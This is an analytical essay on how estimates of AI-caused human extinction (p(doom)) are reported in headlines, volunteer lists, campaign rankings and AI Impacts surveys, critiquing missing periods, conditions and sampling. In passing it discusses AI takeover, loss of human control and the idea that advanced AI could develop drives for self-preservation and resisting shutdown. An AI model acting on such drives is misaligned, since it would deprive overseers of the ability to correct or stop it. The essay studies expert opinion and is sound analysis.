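Some headlines kept "could" and dropped the number. The Nightly ran *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade*, which gives an outcome and a period but no probability, so the warning is about as informative as an executive's "non-zero". Eastern Eye asked in its headline why companies are "unable to do anything" despite "knowing" that AI could kill everyone within the decade. One can know that something is possible, but a reader who sees "knowing" and no percentage will probably think the companies have established a fact,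 when the source was one employee's personal estimate.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, avoided "could" in the headline but omitted "more than". Her summary also says the 10 percent applies "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not attach to his estimate. He did say that no plan for superintelligence exists yet, and Maxwell may have been trying to convey that. But the condition would lead readers to expect his overall estimate to be lower than 10 percent.

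Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* correctly reports that Hubinger hadn't left the company. As a joke, its subheading puts the risk slightly below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The comparison treats a lower limit as an exact figure. It also puts Hubinger's judgment next to odds for a sports league that holds playoffs every year, so anyone can check how accurate past odds were.

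### Getting it right in one sentence

Most of the larger news organizations got Hubinger's name, figure and decade right. The worst mix-ups were at small outlets or ones working from other people's reports. Several of the errors appear only in the headline of an accurate article. In many newsrooms, an editor writes the headline after the reporter has finished and has a dozen words to fit in a speaker, a number, an outcome and a date.

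Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger "personally estimates greater than 10% odds of extinction within a decade". "Estimates" makes clear that this is a judgment, and "personally" separates it from his employer's position. The sentence also includes the lower limit, the outcome and the period. "Extinction" replaces "kill all humans" without changing the meaning. The probability applies directly to the event, without an added "could".

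Financial Express was more explicit about whose number it was, despite the invented quotation. It told readers that the post did not mean Anthropic had officially assigned a 10 percent probability to extinction, and that Hubinger considered the risk from today's models low. These details are hard to fit into a headline, but they change how a reader should interpret it.

Hinton's hedge takes little space to report. Harford's column says in one sentence that Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Axios went further in its explainer on p(doom), warning that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that speakers mean different things by "doom". Next to Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, it printed his remark to CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

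A headline could have reported the estimate as well as Fortune's sentence did. For example, "Anthropic safety lead puts risk of AI killing all humans within decade above 10%" is 14 words long, one fewer than the Fox Business headline.

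## Lists and rankings of named people's numbers

Once a newspaper prints somebody's number, anyone can copy it into a list. The widely read online list that puts Christiano at 50 percent had 39 names at the end of November 2026. Volunteers edit it, and each row has a percentage, usually a date, a line about who the person is and a link to a source. The rows are in alphabetical order, not ranked by percentage, but the percentages share a column, and most readers will scan it to see who is highest.

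Thirteen of the 39 entries have an explanatory note, and only four of those notes give a period for the risk. The first entry is the most carefully defined. In a single sentence on X, a programmer known as 15, who founded the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, put the chance that AI will make humans extinct by 2100 below 1 percent, expecting people to keep finding ways to intervene.

### Ten entries compared with what people said

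The table below adds the outcome, period, condition and date to ten of the entries, using the notes and the speakers' own words. A dash means that neither makes the detail clear. Several of the longer quotations come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page promoting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Name | Listed figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | When said |
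|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | <1% | human extinction | by 2100 | allows for people intervening | September 2026 |
| Sam Altman | >0% | – | – | – | October 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | future "irreversibly messed up" | ten years from powerful AI | powerful AI is built | April 2023 |
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | all humans killed | ten years | – | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | human extinction | – | superintelligence is built | October 2026 |
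| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | AI takeover | – | very powerful AI is built soon | August 2022 |
| Yann LeCun | <0.01% | humanity wiped out | – | – | – |
| Shane Legg | 5–50% | human extinction | a year from human-level AI | AI is "badly done" | 2011 |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | "wiping us all out" | "undefined" | AI exceeds people and runs critical systems | December 2024 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9–99.999999% | humanity wiped out | 100 years | – | 2024 |

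At least one pair can be ranked. Anyone killed by 2036 would also be dead by 2100, so Hubinger's figure implies a risk of more than 10 percent by 2100, well above 15's. This comparison works only because Hubinger's figure is higher and covers a shorter period that falls within the longer one.

Most of the other comparisons need information that nobody supplied. Christiano, Irving and Mostaque all appear at 50 percent, but Christiano's figure includes permanent dystopias, Irving's assumes superintelligence, and Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, said his time period was undefined. Whether Irving is more worried than Hubinger about the next ten years depends on how soon Irving expects superintelligence. Half of 20 percent is 10 percent, so to reach Hubinger's minimum, Irving would need to put the chance that superintelligence arrives and has time to kill everyone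 by 2036 at more than 20 percent.

The entries for Altman and Demis Hassabis both read "more than 0%", which is compatible with any figure above zero, including Yampolskiy's. The note on Hassabis's entry adds that he considered the risk "worth researching really carefully". A reader who sorts the list from low to high will probably still put both men near the bottom, next to people who think the danger is negligible.

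Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has an entry dated 23 May 2025, which is when a volunteer looked up the source, a 2011 interview. The interviewer, Alexander Kruel, was emailing AI researchers. In his standard letter, preserved in *Interview series on risks from AI*, he explained that he was not a journalist and was writing for LessWrong. He asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg thought humans would probably die out eventually, and that technology would likely play a part. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote that he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

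Legg offered the two figures as examples of what the answer might be, but the list presents them as the ends of a range and as fourteen years more recent than they are. Legg may still hold the same view, but the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who is also on the list, raised his estimate from about 20 percent to more than 80 percent in two years.

Other dates are wrong in similar ways. The investor Marc Andreessen's 0 percent is dated June 2024 but cites an article from March. Amodei's entry combines the 10 to 25 percent he gave in 2023 with the date of the 2025 interview in which he said 25. Because the dates partly reflect when volunteers edited the list, the column is an unreliable guide to whether opinion was becoming gloomier.

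Karnofsky and Jan Leike are both listed at 10 to 90 percent. Karnofsky gave those numbers as limits for other people's estimates, and didn't specify where between them his own falls. Leike's range came from his interviewer, who said he hadn't spent much time on his own p(doom) but guessed that it was more than 10 percent and less than 90. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

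Elon Musk's number also comes from someone else. The online list gives him about 10 to 30 percent, but at a conference in March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". Hinton's public range already takes other people's opinions into account, so treating his and Musk's numbers as two separate judgments counts at least some of the same thinking twice.

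### A campaign's ranking and its copies

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, ranks people in its *List of p(doom) values*, from Yampolskiy at the top to LeCun near the bottom. It warns that speakers use different definitions and often give no time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult". Its French counterpart, Pause IA, gives a stronger warning about comparing the estimates in its *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, although "classement" means "ranking".

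Ranking people who gave ranges requires reducing each range to a single number. PauseAI's list places Amodei, who gave 10 to 25 percent, just above the odds of dying from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The list seems to use midpoints, since the midpoint of Amodei's range is 17.5 percent and one chamber in six is 16.7 percent. It therefore places Karnofsky and Leike beside Mostaque, which equates a statement that almost any answer is reasonable with an estimate of 50 percent.

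The roulette entries cause a different problem. One entry, between Yudkowsky and Hendrycks, is ten pulls of the trigger with a spin of the cylinder before each, which kills the player with probability 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 percent. Further down are weekly BASE jumping for a year and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Roulette odds come from counting chambers, and accident rates from records. Nobody can check Hendrycks's 80 percent by either method, but listing it among these risks makes it look like the same kind of quantity.

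PauseAI lists its founder, Joep Meindertsma, at 40 percent, with a note that the other 60 "consists largely of 'we can pause'". The note makes this one of the more informative entries, because it shows that his optimism rests mostly on campaigns like his succeeding. Someone else might give the same number but think a pause is hopeless and expect the technology to turn out fairly safe.

A person can also move up the ranking when the compiler switches to a different one of their answers. In an earlier version, PauseAI put Christiano between Lina Khan, at 15 percent, and Musk, and mentioned in a note that his estimate of cumulative risk rose to 50 percent with human-level AI. The later version lists him at 50 percent, a change that moved him above Musk, Amodei and Bengio and required no new statement from him.

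The press repeated notes from the earlier version. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity and we should stop*, from April 2024, describes a "p(doom) scale" with LeCun at the "cheeriest end" and Yampolskiy at the other. It says Hinton sees a 10 percent chance of AI wiping people out in the next 20 years and LeCun considers doom less likely than an asteroid. Both details match PauseAI's notes, and the article directs readers to "the list".

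The volunteers' online list cites this TechRadar article for LeCun's "less than 0.01%", and uses the article's date as the date of his opinion. The figure therefore probably passed from one list to another through a news story, and neither the lists nor the article quotes LeCun naming a percentage. Someone may have converted the asteroid comparison into a number. Axios gave no percentage for him in September 2026, but reported that he considers any guess a wild one and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a much weaker claim than the asteroid comparison, because someone who puts the chance of nuclear war at several percent could accept it and still have a p(doom) of 1 percent.

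### Yampolskiy's nines

Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, posted his figure of 99.999999 percent on X in March 2024 with a link to PauseAI's list. The list, on which his figure is the highest, was thus part of what prompted him to post it.

Reports differ on the number of nines in Yampolskiy's estimate. TechRadar used eight, the online list gives a range from three to eight, and Axios printed 99.99. These figures are almost indistinguishable on a scale from 0 to 100, but three nines leave a one in a thousand chance of survival and eight leave one in 100 million, a 100,000-fold difference. Measured in odds, Yampolskiy's range is much wider than Karnofsky's 10 to 90 percent, which spans a factor of 81, even though Karnofsky's looks like the vaguest entry in the column.

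Yampolskiy also wants people to abandon the development of advanced AI because he thinks controlling it would be nearly impossible. If his 99.999999% were an unconditional forecast, humanity's total chance of survival, including by taking his advice, would be one in 100 million. The number makes more sense as the chance of doom if somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* suggests instead that he may have been trying to raise concern more than to predict certain doom, though its headline presents the number as a prediction.

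A footnote on the web page for Yudkowsky's book corrects Hinton's claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent sure, saying that five nines "would constitute an insane degree of confidence". The online list has him at more than 95 percent, or odds of more than 19 to 1, compared with about 100 million to 1 for eight nines (99.999999 percent).

### Who gets onto a list

Shendruk introduced the figures in her September 2026 article under a heading to the effect that everyone who's anyone has a p(doom). The online list has no entry for Sundar Pichai, but it has one for Lex Fridman, taken from the transcript of his interview with Pichai. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton are also on the list. To appear there, a person needs to be well known, to have been asked and to have given an answer that fits in the column. People who ask the question as part of their job meet those conditions more easily than most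 AI researchers do.

People who work on preventing AI catastrophes also easily meet the list's criteria for inclusion. They have usually thought about the question before anyone asks them, and their estimate may be why they chose their career. Thirteen of the 39 entries are at 50 percent or higher, even without Hinton's private estimate. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which three-quarters of the answers were 25 percent or lower. The survey has selection problems of its own, but its organizers approached people without knowing what they would say.

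An older copy of the online list included Roko Mijic, who wrote a well-known thought experiment about a vengeful AI, at minus 60 to minus 50 percent. Since a probability can't be negative, he was presumably describing a change in risk, meaning that AI would make doom from other causes less likely.

Extreme answers spread more widely than moderate ones. "Expert puts risk at 7 percent" is a poor headline, and a writer with room for five names will want the highest and the lowest to show the spread. The Axios list of September 2026 named Yampolskiy and LeCun first, followed by Musk, Amodei and Hinton. Yampolskiy and LeCun are therefore likely to appear in almost any short list, however unusual their opinions are, which leaves few places for the dozens of people with moderate estimates.

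Other lists that month included people because of their answers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon", so someone who thought the risk was small could not have been one of them. It embedded a post from Coxon's resignation thread that already had about 24 million views. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* says its five disagree on the odds, but gives no percentage for Bengio or Yudkowsky, so readers can't see how large the disagreement is. These headlines are accurate for collections of warnings, but become misleading if a reader takes, for example, nine warnings from nine experts as a measure of what experts in general think.

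### Twelve people from the laboratories

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews in autumn 2026 with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania, Palisade says in its FAQ that the sample isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had filmed another ten interviews but had not yet published them.

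Smartmania's article narrowed the selection further, giving estimates from only two of the twelve. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 percent. Nanda had once declined to give an interviewer a number because he wasn't confident in it, and his new answer still allows anything from 10 to 100 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* uses Nanda's 10 percent, and his remark that it was "ridiculously high", as its summary for search engines.

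Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* leaves out the condition on Irving's coin-toss estimate and presents it simply as the chance that humanity dies out. The article says his estimate makes the most noise, and that a 10 percent chance of extinction seems almost moderate beside it. Lists tend to have this effect on their lower estimates.

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of what she says because a laboratory pays her. Viewers can weigh that motive for each speaker, but the sampling problem would remain even if all twelve were sincere. The interviews are strong evidence that some people inside these companies think extinction is a serious possibility, but they can't be used to estimate how many of those people's colleagues agree. The ten unpublished interviews wouldn't fix that, since Palisade recruited those people in the same way.

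### Campaigners and economists

The web page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes eleven AI researchers, nine of them with a number. It represents individual speakers more faithfully than the online list does. It gives the right year for Legg's answer and keeps his admission that he didn't know. It also includes two of Christiano's figures, each with its definition, and the interviewer's side of the exchange with Leike.

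The page's choice of speakers and figures can give a lopsided picture of the field even if every quotation is accurate. The lowest figure on the page is 5 percent, the bottom of Legg's range, and LeCun appears only in a parenthesis, as the third winner of Hinton and Bengio's Turing Award. For Hinton, the page uses his own estimate of more than 50 percent and leaves out his lower public range. It quotes Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, at about 20 percent, but her interviewer had asked for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100", which could happen in a disaster that most of humanity survived.

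The page's footnote says that If Anyone Builds It has reservations about p(doom) numbers, which people in Silicon Valley trade "a bit like baseball cards". A single figure doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe from someone who thinks it can but won't. The footnote argues that if most worried experts are in the second group but everyone assumes they are in the first, their pessimism could help cause a preventable disaster. The page still uses the numbers as a sign that experts throughout the field are reporting an emergency, without claiming that the numbers are close to reality. It says even 5 percent is far more than enough to justify shutting the field down. This argument can hold even if each figure is far off, but only if the figures come from a fair sample of the field, which the page's eleven chosen quotations are not.

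Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the listed figures to more technical use. The two economists ask how much AI risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it. They divide the path to doom into four probabilities: that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if they don't at first, it can't be corrected when they later go wrong (p₄). Then:

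P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They chose values for the four steps that reproduce the totals on PauseAI's list. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19 percent, which they match to Bengio's 20. Setting p₁ to 1, p₂ and p₃ to 0.3 and p₄ to 0.5 gives 20 percent, which they match to Amodei. In the first scenario the AI has an even chance of not arriving in the period, while in the second it is certain to arrive and humanity's best hope is that it doesn't take over. This is a very good demonstration that similar totals on a list can conceal very different futures.

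The table is not evidence of what Bengio and Amodei think, and a note under it says that readers shouldn't attribute the four values to the people named. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, nobody has elicited such estimates from experts. That may be true of these exact steps, but Bengio had given ABC News estimates for three similar steps in 2023, and he put the middle one well above 50%.

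The paper repeats some of the lists' weaknesses and adds one. It cites Legg's 5 to 50 percent in the present tense, and gives LeCun 0 percent in the text but less than 0.01 in the table. It also says that industry leaders including Altman have mentioned "about 10–25%" in interviews. Altman isn't on PauseAI's list, and the online list has only his "more than 0%". These problems don't affect the main finding, that even a small risk of extinction would justify large spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner decline to choose a value for p(doom) because the uncertainty is so great.

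The lists are most reliable as evidence of that uncertainty. Yampolskiy and LeCun have both spent their careers on AI, and their estimates would remain far apart under any reasonable choice of outcome, period or condition. Between those two estimates are others from people with similar training, which differ by factors of ten or more. Hanania concludes from a survey with answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 percent that the field "can't agree on anything", and a list of names shows that some of its most eminent members are among those who disagree.

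Adding a name to a list can widen the range of estimates but never narrow it, so a list of 39 people will tend to look more divided than a list of five drawn from the same group. Such a list shows that at least one prominent person holds each view, but not how common the view is.

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by whether they think external controls on AI can work, from "tractable" to "near-certain", and marks those who build or fund the systems. The grouping is meant to show what people disagree about, which gives readers a starting point for arguing with someone's estimate. Two people with the same percentage can be in different groups.

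## Surveys reported as the expert view

To find out how common a view is, someone has to choose a group before knowing what its members think, ask them all the same question and count the answers. Katja Grace, who hosted the dinner that the New Yorker described, surveyed AI researchers this way in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. When a newspaper gives the odds that "AI researchers" put on extinction, the figure usually comes from her organization, AI Impacts.

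A survey avoids several faults of the interview. The wording is on record, no host gives his own number first, and no editor picks the guests for their answers. But a respondent who types 10 into a box is still guessing, partway through a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes, and nobody asks her which part of the question she had in mind.

### The 162 people behind "half of AI researchers"

In 2023, people worried about AI often said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which was sent to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 738 people responded.

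Most of the 738 respondents were not asked the question behind the statistic, because AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents in order to cover more topics. The 162 who answered it gave the probability that people's failure to control advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 10 percent. Another 149 people got the same question with "future AI advances" as the cause, and their median was 5 percent, so anyone who quoted only the 10 percent was reporting the higher of two results.

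Even so, the statistic was a fair summary of the answers. A random sample of 162 people is usually enough to estimate a share to within about eight percentage points, and a different question with 559 answers gave nearly the same result. That question was about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 48 percent of those who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example. The statistic's real faults were that it left out disempowerment and was presented as the view of the whole field, not just of the people who replied.

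### One outcome, three wordings

For the October 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four conferences and journals and found working email addresses for 18,459 authors. A pilot showed that offering $50 raised the response rate, so everyone got the offer. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of those invited, 2,778 people, or 15 percent, took part.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to three versions of the extinction question. All three concerned the same outcome as in 2022, extinction or similar disempowerment, but they varied in cause and deadline. Each respondent saw only one version.

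| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the people asked about the narrower cause gave higher numbers on average. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted herself, but with groups this large, chance alone would produce a three-point gap between the means less than one time in a hundred. The gap in 2022 went the same way. The mention of lost control probably gave people a story to imagine, and a specific story often seems more likely than the general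 event that includes it.

The hundred-year deadline made little difference. Respondents may expect most of the danger within a century, or they may have largely ignored the deadline.

Nearly everyone also got the question about long-run effects, which asks people to assume that machines able to outdo humans at every task will eventually exist. Respondents divided 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9. If anything, it should have been higher than 16, since the category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and respondents were told to assume that the machines get built. The answer format is probably the reason. Someone who gives 40 percent to extinction on this question has only 60 percent left for all other outcomes, whereas the extinction questions don't mention other outcomes.

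### Mean, median and headline

Suppose five researchers give a p(doom) of 1, 2, 5, 12 and 60 percent. The median is 5 and the mean is 16, close to the results for "future AI advances" in 2023. If the most worried researcher moves from 60 to 90 percent, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 5. If instead the researcher in the middle moves from 5 to 10, the median doubles but the mean rises only to 17.

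Reporters covering the 2023 survey mostly chose the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. The median is a sensible way to show what a typical respondent thinks, because a few very high answers can't pull it up. But "researchers think" suggests a shared opinion, which the respondents didn't have. The 25th and 75th percentile answers to the same question were 19 percentage points apart.

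An editor who wanted a more alarming story could have reported the mean, a one in six chance. Another could have used the finding emphasized in the paper's abstract, that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Each version is accurate. A good report would include both the median and the mean, because the gap between them shows that a minority is much more worried than the rest.

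### A median that doubled

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business site, describes the method. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10 percent, or 2,052 people, answered, and 1,580 remained after the organizers removed those they had invited by mistake.

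For "future AI advances", the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3. The mean had risen by only two points in about a year, but because the median had doubled, a headline could truthfully have said that researchers' p(doom) had doubled. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5 or 10 percent, and a small shift of opinion near the middle can move the median from one to the other, as it did with the five researchers. Researchers probably did become somewhat more pessimistic, but by far less than the change in the median would suggest.

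Across the three wordings of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. The claim about "half of researchers" is now based on nine times as many answers as in 2022. But Hanania gives the new survey's lower quartile as 1 percent, so "a quarter of AI researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less" would be an equally accurate headline.

The results came out in the month Jacob Coxon resigned, but the respondents had answered 21 months earlier, so they were not reacting to that autumn's alarm. They were evenly split on the speed of AI development, with 34 percent most optimistic about a faster pace, 34 percent about a slower one and 29 percent about the current one. By November 2026, a newer survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) had found that more than half of researchers favoured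 slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Events may have changed their minds, but a different sample or question could also explain the difference.

A researcher can have a substantial p(doom), say 10 percent, and still worry most about something else, such as deepfakes. In the December 2024 survey, 83 percent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

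### People who would not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and would rather see funding go to people who do.

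Dietterich is right about the assumption in the question on long-run effects, but the three extinction questions don't contain it. The question that does had the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption can't have raised the numbers. His broader complaint, that the survey is about how much to worry and not about what to do, is stronger, because a government couldn't use the percentages to decide which risk to reduce or how.

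Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction without knowing how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. This is a good reason to distrust the answers, though not to assume they are too high. The version of the question that came closest to naming a mechanism, which asked about loss of control, had the highest median and mean.

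Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people had done the same, leaving more junior researchers and people keen to be heard. She also pointed out that the six venues don't include the main conferences on AI ethics, so the survey's "AI researchers" mostly publish technical papers. People at the leading companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

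Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders in effective altruism, a movement that considers AI a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money pays respondents, which makes the sample less biased. She told Scientific American that the field should have "at least one survey" of whether its researchers consider existential risk a concern.

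Her best evidence comes from asking people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. So a worried minority who rushed to take part can't have produced the median. This check is less useful for detecting whether sceptics stayed away, because a sceptic like Dietterich has thought about the subject a good deal and declined to take part for that reason.

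AI Impacts has only a rough idea how common such refusals are. In 2024 it invited people who didn't want to take part to say why, and two of the twelve who replied gave reasons related to how the research might be used. Grace suggests that opinions might explain about a tenth of refusals, though she thinks this unlikely.

Suppose a tenth of the people who didn't respond to the 2023 survey refused on principle and would have answered zero, and the rest would have answered much as the respondents did. The sceptics would then make up about 8.5 percent of the people invited. The median for everyone invited would lie just above the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5 percent. The mean for "future AI advances" would fall from 16 to about 15 percent. Refusals on principle would have to be much more common than Grace's guess to change the result.

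Far less careful sampling can produce a very different number from almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was 40 to 60 percent, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. They also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and the organizers had added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded" to the question. Any of these differences, or two more years of AI progress, could have raised the answers, and the survey can't separate their effects.

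### Forecasters against specialists

AI researchers know their subject, but as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, they have no unusual skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, a mix of specialists in AI or other dangers to humanity and superforecasters, who have a track record of unusually accurate forecasts. Participants worked alone at first and later in teams, and had incentives to persuade one another.

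The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from one in a million or less to 37 percent.

Participants in an ordinary survey may disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The tournament's participants had read each other's arguments at length, which makes it more likely that they disagreed because they started from different assumptions about how often predictions of disaster come true, or how quickly technology changes the world. Each side could also find a reason to discount the other. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and the specialists included people who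 had chosen their field because they feared a catastrophe.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade press article, states that the tournament put the risk "near 3 per cent", which is the median for the specialists alone. The article doesn't mention that the participants with the best forecasting records gave a figure about eight times lower, or that this disagreement was the tournament's main finding. The 3 percent figure also shouldn't be compared directly with the AI Impacts medians, because it covers only extinction, not the broader category of disempowerment.

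### Percentages against odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues, who reported the tournament's results in 2023, also tested how much the answer format matters. They asked one group of college graduates about extinction from AI in the usual way. A second group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million.

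The experiment both asked for odds and gave lightning as an example, so it doesn't show that asking for odds is enough to shrink an estimate. The lightning example may account for much of the drop, because it suggests that rare dangers have odds of one in hundreds of thousands. An empty box marked with a percent sign may raise estimates, because it encourages people to enter a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or one in a hundred.

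AI Impacts doubts that its own medians have this problem. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1, not 5. Grace adds that she knows of only one experiment with this result. She also says that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI, and so have had time to compare the risk with other unlikely events, give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

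This is a good answer if people have a probability in mind before they see the question, but many probably don't and instead work one out on whatever scale the survey provides. A respondent who thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" may write 5 percent on one form and 1 in 100,000 on another, without feeling that either is wrong.

The format of a question affects experts' forecasts too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by certain dates, and asked the other half for the dates at which they would give certain probabilities. The combined forecasts reached 50 percent after 34 years in one format and 17 in the other. This twofold difference is far smaller than a factor of a million, but it comes from AI researchers answering about their own subject.

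### Tools or agents

Percentages can't show why people disagree, so Severin Field asked about the beliefs behind them in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (10 percent) responded. The respondents, two-thirds of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had distilled from earlier interviews with AI experts.

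The answers fell into two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Toby Walsh, who told ABC News that machines have no wants, would fit easily into the first cluster. Two people from different clusters would probably learn more about their disagreement by discussing whether AI systems will have goals than by exchanging percentages.

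The clusters' views overlap. About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120 percent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and often reads headlines citing 50 percent could reasonably hold both views.

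Field also found that the least concerned people knew the least about AI safety research. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. According to the abstract, only 21 percent of experts had heard of it. The paper's breakdown implies a higher figure, since 37 percent said they knew at least a little about it, but most respondents were still unfamiliar with one of the main arguments for worrying.

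Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its concepts. That will help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since researchers who find the whole idea implausible have little reason to study its vocabulary. The sample can't settle this, because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

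### When a survey result reaches the news

The Harvard audience and the AI researchers answered nearly the same question, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to a different one. In it, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

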